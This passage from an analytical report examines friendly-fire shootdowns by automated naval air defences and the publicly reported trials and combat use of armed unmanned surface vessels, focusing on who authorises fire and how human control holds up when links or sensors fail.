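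Aegis had measured the airliner's flight correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the plane was climbing at 10,000 feet, flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the civilian air corridor. The crew told Rogers that it was descending at a fighter's speed. Their account reached Washington, where Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts.

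Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the sailors and not the machine. That is mostly fair, but the display design made the error easier to make. A console showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the previous reading and compare the two during a gun battle.

The rules in force, revised after the attack on the *Stark*, allowed self-defence against hostile intent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe defended Rogers by saying that he "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. This reverses the self-defence test, which does not require an aircraft to show that it is harmless. Rogers knew what had happened to the *Stark*, so his reasoning is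 easy to understand, but it put the burden of proof on a pilot who did not know he was under suspicion.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Secretary of Defense approved the inquiry's findings and ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. The Navy later funded laboratory work on decisions under stress. If Washington narrowed the test for hostile intent, the change did not last in the published rules, which in 2005 still let a commander fire before an attack began.

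### JS Yūgiri, 4 June 1996

The Phalanx aboard the Japanese destroyer JS *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft during an exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's gunners. Both airmen ejected, and the destroyer picked them up.

A Japanese navy official initially said that a mechanical problem might be to blame, and the two navies stopped their ships from using live ammunition until an investigation was complete, according to *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). In October, the Japanese investigation blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). The gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within range, and the gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target.

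On the day of the accident, a Japanese defence official said the tow cable was 100 yards long, when three miles was more usual, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996). With a three-mile cable, an aircraft can fly past the ship and leave the gun's one-mile range before the target enters it, but a 100-yard cable puts both within range at almost the same time. If that early figure was right, the order to fire was unsafe at almost any moment.

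No rule of engagement was at issue, because no enemy was involved. The safeguard was a procedure for deciding when people could release the gun to fire. After that, the gun could not distinguish an aircraft with two men aboard from the object it was towing.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser fired missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 fighters. It missed one and hit the other, whose crew of two ejected and survived.

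Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws its timeline from the Navy's investigation. The carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen around 5 p.m. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had no Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, and the strike group reassigned some returning jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. The cruiser's crew concluded that all friendly aircraft had landed and labelled the two jets "unknown". The cruiser fired between 11:25 and 11:26. Someone asked the ship over the radio to stop shooting. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

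By then, the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had broken down repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's account of the report, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, puts the breakdowns of the ship's identification systems at an average of 11 a day. The crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. When the jet reappeared, an operator mistook it for an incoming missile.

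Eyer, who relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its report, says one operator had received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. He says another recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. He also writes that the ships had orders that night to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly".

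A broken IFF could be so dangerous under that order because the safeguard for friendly aircraft and the firing rule depended on the same signal. A working IFF blocks shots at friendly aircraft. When it fails without anybody noticing, every friendly jet appears not to have identified itself, which was the condition for shooting.

The investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, although they accepted that his team could not help him regain his understanding of events. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, lists three causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and too little "forceful backup", or juniors speaking up when they think a senior is wrong. The cruiser had spent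 only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

The summary does not mention equipment and so understates its role, much as the first verdicts on the *Vincennes* left out the ship's displays. A senior officer told The War Zone that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, and another said that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers.

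It also took too long to stop the firing. For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer supervising the battle for the strike group gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. The second missile launched about a minute after the first. A prompt order to hold fire might have prevented that launch or allowed the missile to be destroyed in flight. The crew survived only because the missile happened to pass one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

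### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a highly automated, land-based air defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three airmen. Another battery tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

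The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11 if the other nine are the Iraqi missiles that the Patriot batteries appear to have destroyed. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing reported that crews had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined. A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, as Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reported. The *Gettysburg* investigators described a closely related fault 21 years later.

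### Errors of the machine, of identification and of judgment

| Case | Machine | Identification | Judgment | Known changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | A possible missing alarm, never confirmed | The crew took the jet's radar to be searching, not aiming | Gun not in automatic, ship not turned, warnings late | Gulf ROE pressed captains to act sooner |
| *Vincennes* | Correct measurements, poor display of altitude | A climbing airliner taken for a diving fighter | The captain wanted proof that the aircraft was harmless | Research on decisions under stress |
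| *Yūgiri* | The gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target | None by the crew, who knew the aircraft was friendly | Order to fire given too early | Temporary halt to live firing |
| Patriot | Misclassified aircraft | Crews accepted the wrong labels | Training had neglected aircraft | New hardware, software and procedures |
| *Gettysburg* | IFF, Link 16 and software faults | Friendly jets taken for missiles | The captain fired despite contrary information, and nobody ordered a halt | Over $55 million of Aegis fixes and 15 training initiatives |

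A person ordered the fire in all three mistaken naval shootdowns. Only the *Yūgiri* case comes close to the familiar fear of a weapon that picks a victim while its supervisor looks on. Aboard the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, a human in the loop approved the mistaken shot on bad information. Requiring approval adds little protection if the person approving can see only what the machine or a mistaken colleague reports. It gives more protection when there is also an independent source of information, such as a lookout, a second radar or a controller on the carrier who knows where the jets are, and when whoever has that information can make themselves heard.

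The changes that followed these incidents were mostly to equipment and training. Only the *Stark* incident is known to have led to a revision of firing rules, which made it easier to shoot. The Navy may since have tightened classified rules or changed preset values without announcing it.

### Why the published cases are a poor sample

These cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because navies investigate a lost aircraft at length and sometimes publish the result, but issue at most a press release when the system works. The Houthis tried to engage the US Navy more than 200 times between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg* shootdown, according to Air Force Times, and more than 30 American surface warships took part in the sustained fighting. Nobody has published how many of the Navy's shots used an automatic mode, or how often a supervisor stopped one.

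The published record also leaves out failures. The crew's targeting of a third jet became public only because a missile hit the first. If a crew nearly fires on a friendly aircraft but stops in time, the public may never see a record of it. Even the *Gettysburg* report is incomplete, because the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how such weapons fail, but they are almost useless for estimating the failure rate.

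### What carries over to a vessel with no crew

An IFF failure like the one on the *Gettysburg* would be worse on a USV. The cruiser had a large radar, trained technicians and a radar aircraft overhead, yet its watch did not know that IFF was down. A USV has smaller sensors and no technician, and its operator learns of a fault only if the boat detects and reports it. Designers could allow automatic fire only if the identification equipment had recently passed a test, so that a fault would switch the weapon to manual, but this would sometimes leave the boat defenceless.

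Stopping a shot would also be harder on a USV, because any delay or failure in the link would add to the time the officer takes. The *Gettysburg* had working voice radio, and the officer who could have halted the fire still took almost five minutes.

Rogers was under pressure to fire early because he was in a gun battle and knew what had happened to the *Stark*. That pressure does not apply in the same way to an empty USV, which has no crew to lose. The case for automatic defence aboard a crewed ship therefore does not justify the same settings on a USV that is defending only itself. The Pentagon's 2023 directive nevertheless exempts supervised weapons from senior review whether they defend a crewed ship or a USV.

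A captain aboard a cruiser can have presets updated as conditions change, for example by having a doctrine statement switched off when strike aircraft are due back or a sector narrowed when a ferry appears. A USV that has lost its link keeps its last settings while the aircraft and ships around it change. The simplest protection is an expiry time, after which the vessel stops firing automatically unless an operator renews its permission. To set that time, the navy would have to decide how long a captain's judgement stays valid once the captain can no longer observe the vessel's surroundings.

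## Live-fire trials of armed unmanned vessels

The public record of a live-fire USV trial is usually a press release, a few photographs or a short video, whereas investigators reconstructed the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* shootings almost minute by minute. Accounts of the trials identify the boat and the weapon but rarely who approved the shot, and none of the American accounts below includes the ROE for the event.

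### The swarm boats of 2014 and the Navy's lawyers

The demonstration that first drew attention to firing rules for USVs involved no reported shots. Over two weeks in August 2014, the Navy's science agency, the Office of Naval Research (ONR), operated up to 13 small boats on the James River in Virginia. The boats escorted a larger Navy ship and then swarmed around a simulated enemy vessel, according to ONR's *The Future Is Now* (2014). Software called CARACaS let them choose their own routes and coordinate their movements. Some of the 13 may have been remotely controlled, since IEEE Spectrum described the novelty as five unmanned boats acting together.

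Tucker (2014) reported in *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* that the boats carried loudspeakers, flashing lights, a .50-calibre machine gun and a microwave weapon between them. After a helicopter crew noticed a suspicious boat, the escorts were alerted and found it with radar and infrared sensors, surrounded it and warned it off. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, the head of the Office of Naval Research, said the manoeuvre would previously have taken 40 people and now took one.

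Klunder also said that such boats could have saved the destroyer USS *Cole*. In 2000, attackers in a small boat full of explosives hit the ship off Yemen, killing 17 sailors. Unmanned boats might have kept the attackers away, but only after somebody had recognised the approaching boat as a threat, as the helicopter crew did on the James River.

A sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire, and ONR officials told reporters that there was "always a human in the loop", according to Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats*. This was stricter than the Pentagon's 2012 directive required. One sailor controlled all 13 boats, but the demonstration had only one simulated enemy, so it could not show how that sailor would cope with more than one.

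Officials also disclosed that a boat stops when it loses contact with its controller. This is safe on a river that the Navy controls, but in a strait, an enemy who jammed the link could halt the whole escort at once and then tow the boats away.

When a Vice reporter asked the Navy about the ROE for these boats, a phone operator answered that "all of that is still being worked out by our JAG department" (the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Navy's lawyers) and that officials could not share specifics. Robert Brizzolara, who managed the programme, wrote in an email that the demonstration had not focused on ROE or weapons fire. He said that operational details beyond the human in the loop were classified, and that future demonstrations could include ROE.

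The phone operator's answer is weak evidence that the rules are undefined today. She was not a lawyer, and she spoke 12 years ago about a research project still a year from field testing. Her answer and Brizzolara's email also mix two meanings of "undefined", since some rules were apparently unfinished and others were secret. The SROE would have applied to a sailor firing one of these guns regardless. No known public document records what the lawyers decided.

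In an ONR video, Klunder said the Navy could tell an approaching boat that "you've come too close and we're now going to destroy your vessel". Under the published SROE, distance alone does not establish hostile intent, so someone would still have to judge why the boat kept coming after the warnings. Klunder may have been shortening the explanation for a general audience.

Two years later, the Office of Naval Research held another demonstration in the lower Chesapeake Bay, where boats patrolled by themselves under remote supervision, according to its *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016).

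### The SM-6 launch from USV Ranger

In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of a missile launch from *Ranger*, a 59-metre former supply vessel that it had converted to test unmanned operations. In it, a container on the aft deck raises four launch cells upright and fires one SM-6, a long-range missile for use against aircraft, incoming missiles and ships. Scott, in *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*, wrote that the launch was believed to have taken place in late 2020, probably on a test range off California. Leidos, a defence company that lists *Ranger* among its projects, dates the launch to 2021.

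In a post reproduced in The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021), the Pentagon named the missile, the launcher and the vessel and praised "game-changing" concepts. The post did not disclose the target, the range, whether the missile hit, where the operator sat or who approved the launch. Vessels in this programme have sailed with about six people aboard, and the Pentagon did not disclose whether anyone was aboard *Ranger* during the launch.

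Scott reported that a third party supplied the targeting data, so the decisions that matter for ROE were probably made elsewhere. Somebody had to select the target from another sensor's data, decide that the data was recent enough and order the launch. The video shows that a launcher in a container can work on a converted supply ship, but it contains no evidence about those decisions.

### Task Force 59's missile boat in the Gulf

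Task Force 59, the US Navy's unit for unmanned systems and AI in the Middle East, fired munitions from an unmanned surface vessel (USV) on 23 October 2023 during an exercise called Digital Talon. The vessel, a small, fast T38 Devil Ray made by MARTAC, carried the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, a small tube-launched munition. Each of several firings hit a target boat directly, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023). The command called this the first use of lethal munitions from USVs in the region but did not give the range.

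Crewed ships and unmanned craft together identified the target, and the Devil Ray, a separate unmanned platform, then fired at it. A person ashore at the task force's Robotics Operations Center "made the engagement decisions". That is the clearest official statement about who decided to fire in any of these American trials, and it describes a human in the loop. It leaves out what the operator could see, whether a superior had to agree, and under what authority the operator acted.

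The target's identity was never in doubt. A photograph in *U.S. 5th Fleet Conducts Unmanned Exercise in the Arabian Gulf* (2023), from the military's media service, DVIDS, shows the minesweeper USS *Dextrous* lowering a live-fire target into the water that day. Task Force 59 repeated the exercise on 27 November, when the same type of boat and munition destroyed another training target, according to a DVIDS caption (2023).

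In September, before the October firing, the Navy used unmanned craft for a much harder identification task. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command reported that over several days they tracked ships and small boats of Iran's navy and Revolutionary Guards in and around the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's busiest waterways. The craft were on patrol and did not attack anything, and the published accounts do not describe an event that combined such identification with firing.

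### The GARC attack on the former USS Peleliu

On 17 July 2026, days after the Corsair strike on Bandar Abbas, the Navy drove an explosive-laden USV into its retired amphibious assault ship USS *Peleliu*, which several navies sank during the Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) exercise off Hawaii. The USV was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat that can carry up to 1,000 pounds, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reported that the warhead left a substantial hole in *Peleliu*'s hull at the waterline.

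The crew of another vessel launched the GARC at sea, and operators then took control from a centre at the Pacific Missile Range Facility on the west coast of Kauai. They steered the boat, identified the target and attacked it, all from beyond the line of sight, according to DVIDS's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026). Logan Moore, a second-class petty officer in the Navy's new robotics speciality, was at the helm. Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein commands his unit, Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32. The Navy's account does not name who authorised the attack or mention rules of engagement.

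It is also unclear how much the software did. Military Times reported that operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar. The mention of a sailor at the helm suggests manual control, but it could also describe someone supervising a boat that steers itself. If Moore steered the boat all the way, it might count as a manually guided munition and fall outside Directive 3000.09.

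A second GARC filmed the explosion and the Tomahawk missile strikes that followed. In a real attack, a second boat could film the damage for assessment, which a one-way boat cannot do because it is destroyed in the explosion.

A USV built by Saildrone also launched missiles off Hawaii that summer. They were JAGMs, a type designed for helicopters and other aircraft, according to Naval Today's *Saildrone's USV fires JAGM missiles in live test off Hawaii* (2026). *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (Amir, 2026) reports that the vessel launched two missiles during RIMPAC. The Saildrone boats that Iran seized in 2022 were unarmed.

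### Israeli and Turkish boats

The Israeli company Rafael developed the Protector, a 9-metre boat with a stabilised gun mount, partly in response to the attack on the *Cole*. A commander and an operator control it from shore or from a crewed ship. Singapore's navy sent Protectors to the Persian Gulf in 2005, and Rafael fired Spike guided missiles from one in 2017. Turkey's ULAQ hit a target with a laser-guided Cirit rocket during a naval exercise in May 2021.

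A laser-guided rocket flies towards the spot a laser marks, so the operator or the boat's software must keep the beam on the target until impact. An operator who notices a mistake might be able to divert the rocket by moving the beam away, but only if the video reaches the operator quickly enough and the boat holds its aim in the waves. A hit on a practice target shows that the aiming works, but not whether an operator could divert a rocket in time.

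### The American trials compared

The US Navy or the Pentagon has released an account of each of these four events:

| Event | Vessel and weapon | Target and range | What ran autonomously | Operator and decision to fire | Rules disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James River, August 2014 | Up to 13 boats, with a .50-calibre gun among the payloads; no reported shots | A simulated enemy boat, which they encircled | Route choice and coordinated movement | One sailor controlled the boats, and a sailor would have to initiate any fire | Human in the loop; a boat stops if it loses contact |
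| *Ranger*, disclosed September 2021 | Converted supply vessel, SM-6 missile | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; a third party supplied targeting data | None |
| Digital Talon, 23 October 2023 | T38 Devil Ray, small guided munition | A target boat at an undisclosed range | Undisclosed | An operator ashore made the engagement decisions | None beyond the operator's role |
| *Peleliu*, 17 July 2026 | GARC, explosive warhead | A retired ship, which the boat itself struck | Undisclosed | Operators on Kauai, with a petty officer at the helm; authorising officer not named | None |

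Although it involved the least shooting, the 2014 demonstration produced the most information about control, possibly because ONR was promoting software and had to explain what the software would and would not do. The later announcements were about weapons, and a navy has less to gain from describing the restrictions on a weapon it expects to use.

### What a hit can and cannot establish

The Gulf and *Peleliu* trials are good evidence that a USV can deliver a weapon to a target when people order it to. Operators can do this from shore, with a boat small enough for a ship to launch. The trials were a necessary step, because a navy has little reason to write detailed firing rules for a weapon that does not work.

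Even the reliability of the weapons remains uncertain. The Navy reported a direct hit every time in October 2023 but not the number of shots. If all *n* shots hit, the highest miss rate *p* that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Five hits out of five are consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%, and 30 hits out of 30 are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 9.5%. The calculation assumes that shots are independent and fired in the same conditions, so it doesn't apply to rougher seas or targets that return fire.

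To measure how often an operator or the software picks the wrong target, testers need to include vessels that the boat should leave alone. If a trial area contains only one target, a boat that attacked everything it detected would get a perfect score, so more hits would not help measure mistaken attacks.

The Navy carries out a sinking exercise only after surveying the area for people, ships and aircraft, according to MarineLink's *US, Partner Nations Conduct Live-Fire Sinking During RIMPAC 26* (2026), and the *Peleliu* sank more than 50 nautical miles off Kauai. This precaution is well justified, but it removes the conditions that make an engagement in a crowded strait difficult. Testers could restore them by simulating the weapon. For example, they could send a gun-armed USV with an empty magazine through a mixture of fishing boats, ferries and mock attackers, without telling the operator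 which was which. They would then have to count the shots the operator rightly withheld as well as the correct ones.

The published accounts of the three firings do not mention jamming either. Jamming could cut the link completely, or it could delay video by a few seconds or block every third command, which an operator might find harder to recognise. Testers could cut or delay the link when the operator does not expect it and record what the boat does with a target it has already selected. The Navy may have run such tests without publishing the results, since Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts.

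No trial on a range can fully reproduce a decision under real ROE. Planners chose the *Peleliu* as a target long beforehand, and the ship had no crew who might surrender or turn out to be lost. The sailor at the GARC's helm did not have to decide whether the ship showed hostile intent. Earlier in 2026, the same Navy division played the attackers in BALTOPS, a NATO exercise in the Baltic where allied ships practised defending themselves against simulated drone boats. The defenders faced the harder judgements in that exercise because they had to decide when an approaching boat had become a threat.

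### Seahawk's deployment with the Theodore Roosevelt

The Navy moved from trials to an operational deployment in autumn 2026, when the medium USV *Seahawk* sailed with the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts. Leidos, which built *Seahawk*, described it as the first vessel of its kind to deploy operationally with a carrier strike group. *Seahawk* is 42 metres long and displaces 145 tons, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). According to that report, the carrier left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, but acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao gave the deployment date as 8 October.

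Cao announced the deployment at an Army conference on 14 October. He called the vessel a force multiplier and said, "Imagine having more guns out there." He did not name it, and Navy spokespeople would not confirm the model (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Leidos had already named *Seahawk* in a statement on 8 September.

Cao's remark does not show that *Seahawk* is armed. He may have been describing what such vessels could add in future, or using "guns" loosely to mean extra ships. When Leidos delivered *Seahawk* in 2021, it was unarmed and designed mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Navy has not released the vessel's configuration for this voyage. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según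 Leidos* (2026) noted that Leidos did not claim in its September statement that the vessel carried weapons.

Before the deployment, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, thought the Navy was probably not ready to have *Seahawk* deliver weapons. He expected it to study how the vessel could usefully carry them, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, expected surveillance and perhaps electronic warfare. The evidence suggests that *Seahawk* was unarmed, though the *Ranger* launch shows that a navy can add missiles to a ship by putting a container on its deck.

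An unarmed *Seahawk* can sail without the weapons testing and legal review that Directive 3000.09 requires. If the Navy loaded a launcher during the voyage, the directive would apply from then on, and outsiders would probably not know.

An unarmed *Seahawk* could still influence a decision to fire. In April 2021 the destroyer USS *John Finn* hit a target well beyond its line of sight with an SM-6, using a track built by crewed and unmanned systems together, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Unmanned Battle Problem Missile Launch Integrates Manned and Unmanned Systems* (2021). *Seahawk* took part in the same exercise, although the Navy's account does not establish that it contributed to the track. In such an engagement, the captain who fires is aboard a crewed ship and has ordinary ROE, but may depend on a sensor that nobody is close enough to check. The *Gettysburg* shootdown showed the danger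 of relying on equipment that has failed without the crew knowing.

Leidos has disclosed more about how *Seahawk* navigates than the Navy has about what the vessel is allowed to do. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports the manufacturer's claims that it can avoid collisions, steer around restricted areas and switch to other communications paths if its main link fails, and that it kept to its route without GPS in tests. A vessel that can still navigate after losing GPS might be less certain of the positions of the ships around it, so a navy could sensibly let it keep sailing while withdrawing any permission to fire.

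The Navy did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about how the voyage would shape its concept of operations for unmanned vessels. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security thought the Navy had probably already written some concepts and would revise them as it learned. Richards (2026) made a similar case in *Prototype Warfare* for repeated work alongside crewed ships. Richards argued that a long voyage demonstrates engineering, while work with the fleet starts to show how commanders can use a vessel when communications degrade.

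Martin expected the Navy to test how reliably it could communicate with *Seahawk* and whether to keep it near the carrier or send it over the horizon. If the Navy later arms vessels like it, their distance from the controlling warship will affect control as well as tactics. A nearby USV can use a short, direct radio link, and it is easier to argue that it is legally an extension of that warship. Over the horizon, a USV can find threats earlier and put fewer sailors at risk, but its operator depends on a relay and has no lookout who can see the same target.

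## Combat use of armed unmanned vessels

Ukraine has used armed USVs in combat far more than any other country, while the United States has publicly acknowledged one such attack. Combat involves conditions that the trials left out, such as jamming, gunfire and people aboard the target. However, most accounts come from the attacker, who decides which video to release. Footage from a boat's bow can suggest that somebody was steering, but it cannot show who approved the target or what the boat would have done if its link had failed.

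### Ukraine's attacks on warships

In an early attempt in September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive boats controlled through the Starlink satellite network towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats lost contact and washed ashore without exploding, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink. Musk confirmed a year later that he had refused a request to switch on coverage around Crimea for the attack. The boats apparently could not finish an attack without their operators, so a private company's decision about coverage had the same effect as an order to hold fire, although nobody in Ukraine's chain of command had given one.

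The raid of 29 October 2022 reached the fleet. Russia's defence ministry counted seven boats and nine aerial drones, and admitted only minor damage to a minesweeper. Video from the boats' own cameras showed one boat, under fire, turning towards a warship. This suggests that a person was steering, though software could have held the course over the last few hundred metres. It is also unclear whether planners assigned a ship to each boat or left operators to choose on arrival. Every warship in the harbour was Russian, so an operator who picked the wrong one would still have hit a lawful target.

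Russia then began building up defences against USVs around its Crimean bases, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026). Ukraine also attacked ships outside port. Its military intelligence agency, HUR, claimed attacks on the corvette *Ivanovets* on 1 February 2024, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* on 14 February and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* on 5 March. All three attacks used the Magura V5, a small explosive boat. HUR released night-time video of the *Ivanovets* attack, filmed from several boats as they ran at the ship one after another.

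The Maritime Executive credits Ukraine with developing purpose-built hulls, control from beyond the horizon and swarming tactics. Sending boats in succession helps overwhelm a ship's guns. It also helps with control, because the operator of the third boat may be able to see what the first two did and turn away if the ship is already sinking. HUR has not disclosed whether its operators had orders to turn away. It is also unclear from HUR's claims whether the boats could keep following a moving ship by themselves if jamming cut the video near the end of an attack.

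Ukraine set up a USV brigade in August 2023. Its operators come mainly from HUR and the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the domestic security agency, with the rest from the navy. The two agencies retain operational control. Any Ukrainian firing rules for these boats may therefore be in the orders of intelligence services, which are even less likely than a navy to publish them.

Two other uses make the link between an operator's decision and the damage less direct. HUR claimed hits on two KS-701 speedboats off Crimea in May 2024 and a third in August. These boats are much closer in size to an ordinary motorboat than to a corvette, so an operator would need more than an outline on a screen to know who was aboard. In June 2024 the SBU reported that its Sea Baby boats had laid more than 15 mines near Crimea and that the mines had damaged four Russian warships. An operator can control where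 a boat drops a mine, but whichever ship comes along later can set it off, after the boat and its camera have gone.

### Magura boats against aircraft

Russian helicopters hunted Ukraine's unmanned boats, and Ukraine responded by arming some of them with air-to-air missiles. In May 2024 Russia released footage of a Ka-29 helicopter firing its gun at a boat that carried an R-73, a heat-seeking missile made for fighter jets. The boat appeared to have fired one missile before the helicopter destroyed it.

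On 31 December 2024, HUR announced that a Magura V5 had shot down a Mi-8 helicopter off western Crimea. In May 2025 it claimed to have shot down a Su-30 fighter near the Russian port of Novorossiysk, and its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, later raised the claim to two. Amir treats the helicopter kills as fact and the fighter as a claim, which seems about right. Amir attributes the kills to adapted R-73s, whereas Budanov said that American AIM-9 Sidewinders had hit the fighters. *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026) includes a HUR picture of the newer Magura 7 with Sidewinders aboard.

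Both missiles home in on heat. The seeker normally has to detect the aircraft before launch, so somebody or something must point the missile at it and confirm that it has locked on. After launch the missile guides itself, and an operator cannot recall it. HUR has not published enough about the firing sequence to classify the system under the American definitions, though it mentions operators and does not claim that the boats chose their own targets.

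These are the closest cases in the combat record to an armed patrol vessel meeting something unexpected, because planners could not have known exactly which aircraft would appear. But the operators had an easier decision than a captain in a busy strait in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine were at war, and civil flights had avoided the northern Black Sea since the 2022 invasion. A Russian military aircraft was a lawful target whether or not it was about to attack, so the operators had to identify the aircraft but did not have to judge its crew's intent.

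### The tankers of late 2025

On 28 November 2025, sea drones hit two empty oil tankers, *Kairos* and *Virat*, in the Black Sea off Turkey. Both were under Western sanctions and bound for Novorossiysk. Ukrainian security officials told reporters that the SBU and the navy had carried out the attacks with Sea Baby drones, and released video of boats heading for the ships' sterns. *Virat* came under attack again the next day. Both crews survived, and Turkish authorities confirmed that the ships had been in distress. On 10 December the SBU claimed an attack on a third tanker, *Dashan*, also bound for Novorossiysk.

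The attackers evidently knew which ships they wanted to hit. A planner can look up a ship's name, owner, sanctions listings and voyage history days beforehand, so the operator mainly has to confirm that the ship on the screen is the intended target. The video suggests that operators could see the target late in the approach, but Ukraine has not disclosed whether they could still divert the boats, or what a boat would do if it lost its link near another tanker.

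Aiming at the stern can disable a ship without sinking it, but it also puts the explosion near the engine room, where people work. An operator attacking a merchant ship therefore has to consider civilians, which an operator attacking a corvette largely does not, even if the choice of ship was correct. That choice is also open to dispute, since a merchant ship is a lawful target only in certain circumstances, and a sanctions listing is not one of them. Planners and lawyers should settle these questions before launch, because judging a tanker's intentions in the last two minutes would not resolve them.

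### Three Corsairs at Bandar Abbas

The American attack of 12 July 2026 was a small part of a larger operation. Fighter aircraft, warships and one-way aerial drones also struck air defences, coastal radars, missile sites and small boats that day, gCaptain reported. Three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the naval base, according to *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), a U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) video with a short caption.

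The 24-second video shows each boat separately as it approaches the shore, and two of the clips seem to show the same dock, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026). It then switches to a bow camera on one boat as it heads for a dock with a small submarine on it, and ends with three explosions filmed from above. Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* noted that the boats came in at different angles. The Aviationist (2026) reported that outside analysts matched the images to a location deep inside the base and identified the submarine as a Ghadir, a midget type that Iran uses in shallow water.

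The explosion destroyed the boat, so the footage from its bow was almost certainly sent by radio beforehand, which means at least one Corsair could transmit video during its final approach. The footage does not show whether an operator was watching live or could send a command back. An aircraft was also filming from overhead. If its video reached a commander with the authority to stop the attack, that commander would have had a second view of the dock.

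Central Command did not disclose who approved the target. According to The Aviationist, a U.S. defence official told USNI News that the command had run the operation directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy. That is slightly surprising, because Task Force 59 had brought the Corsairs into service in the region in March and operated the one that rescued the helicopter crew in June. The approval could still have come from the head of Central Command, a subordinate, or from Washington as part of approving the whole wave of strikes.

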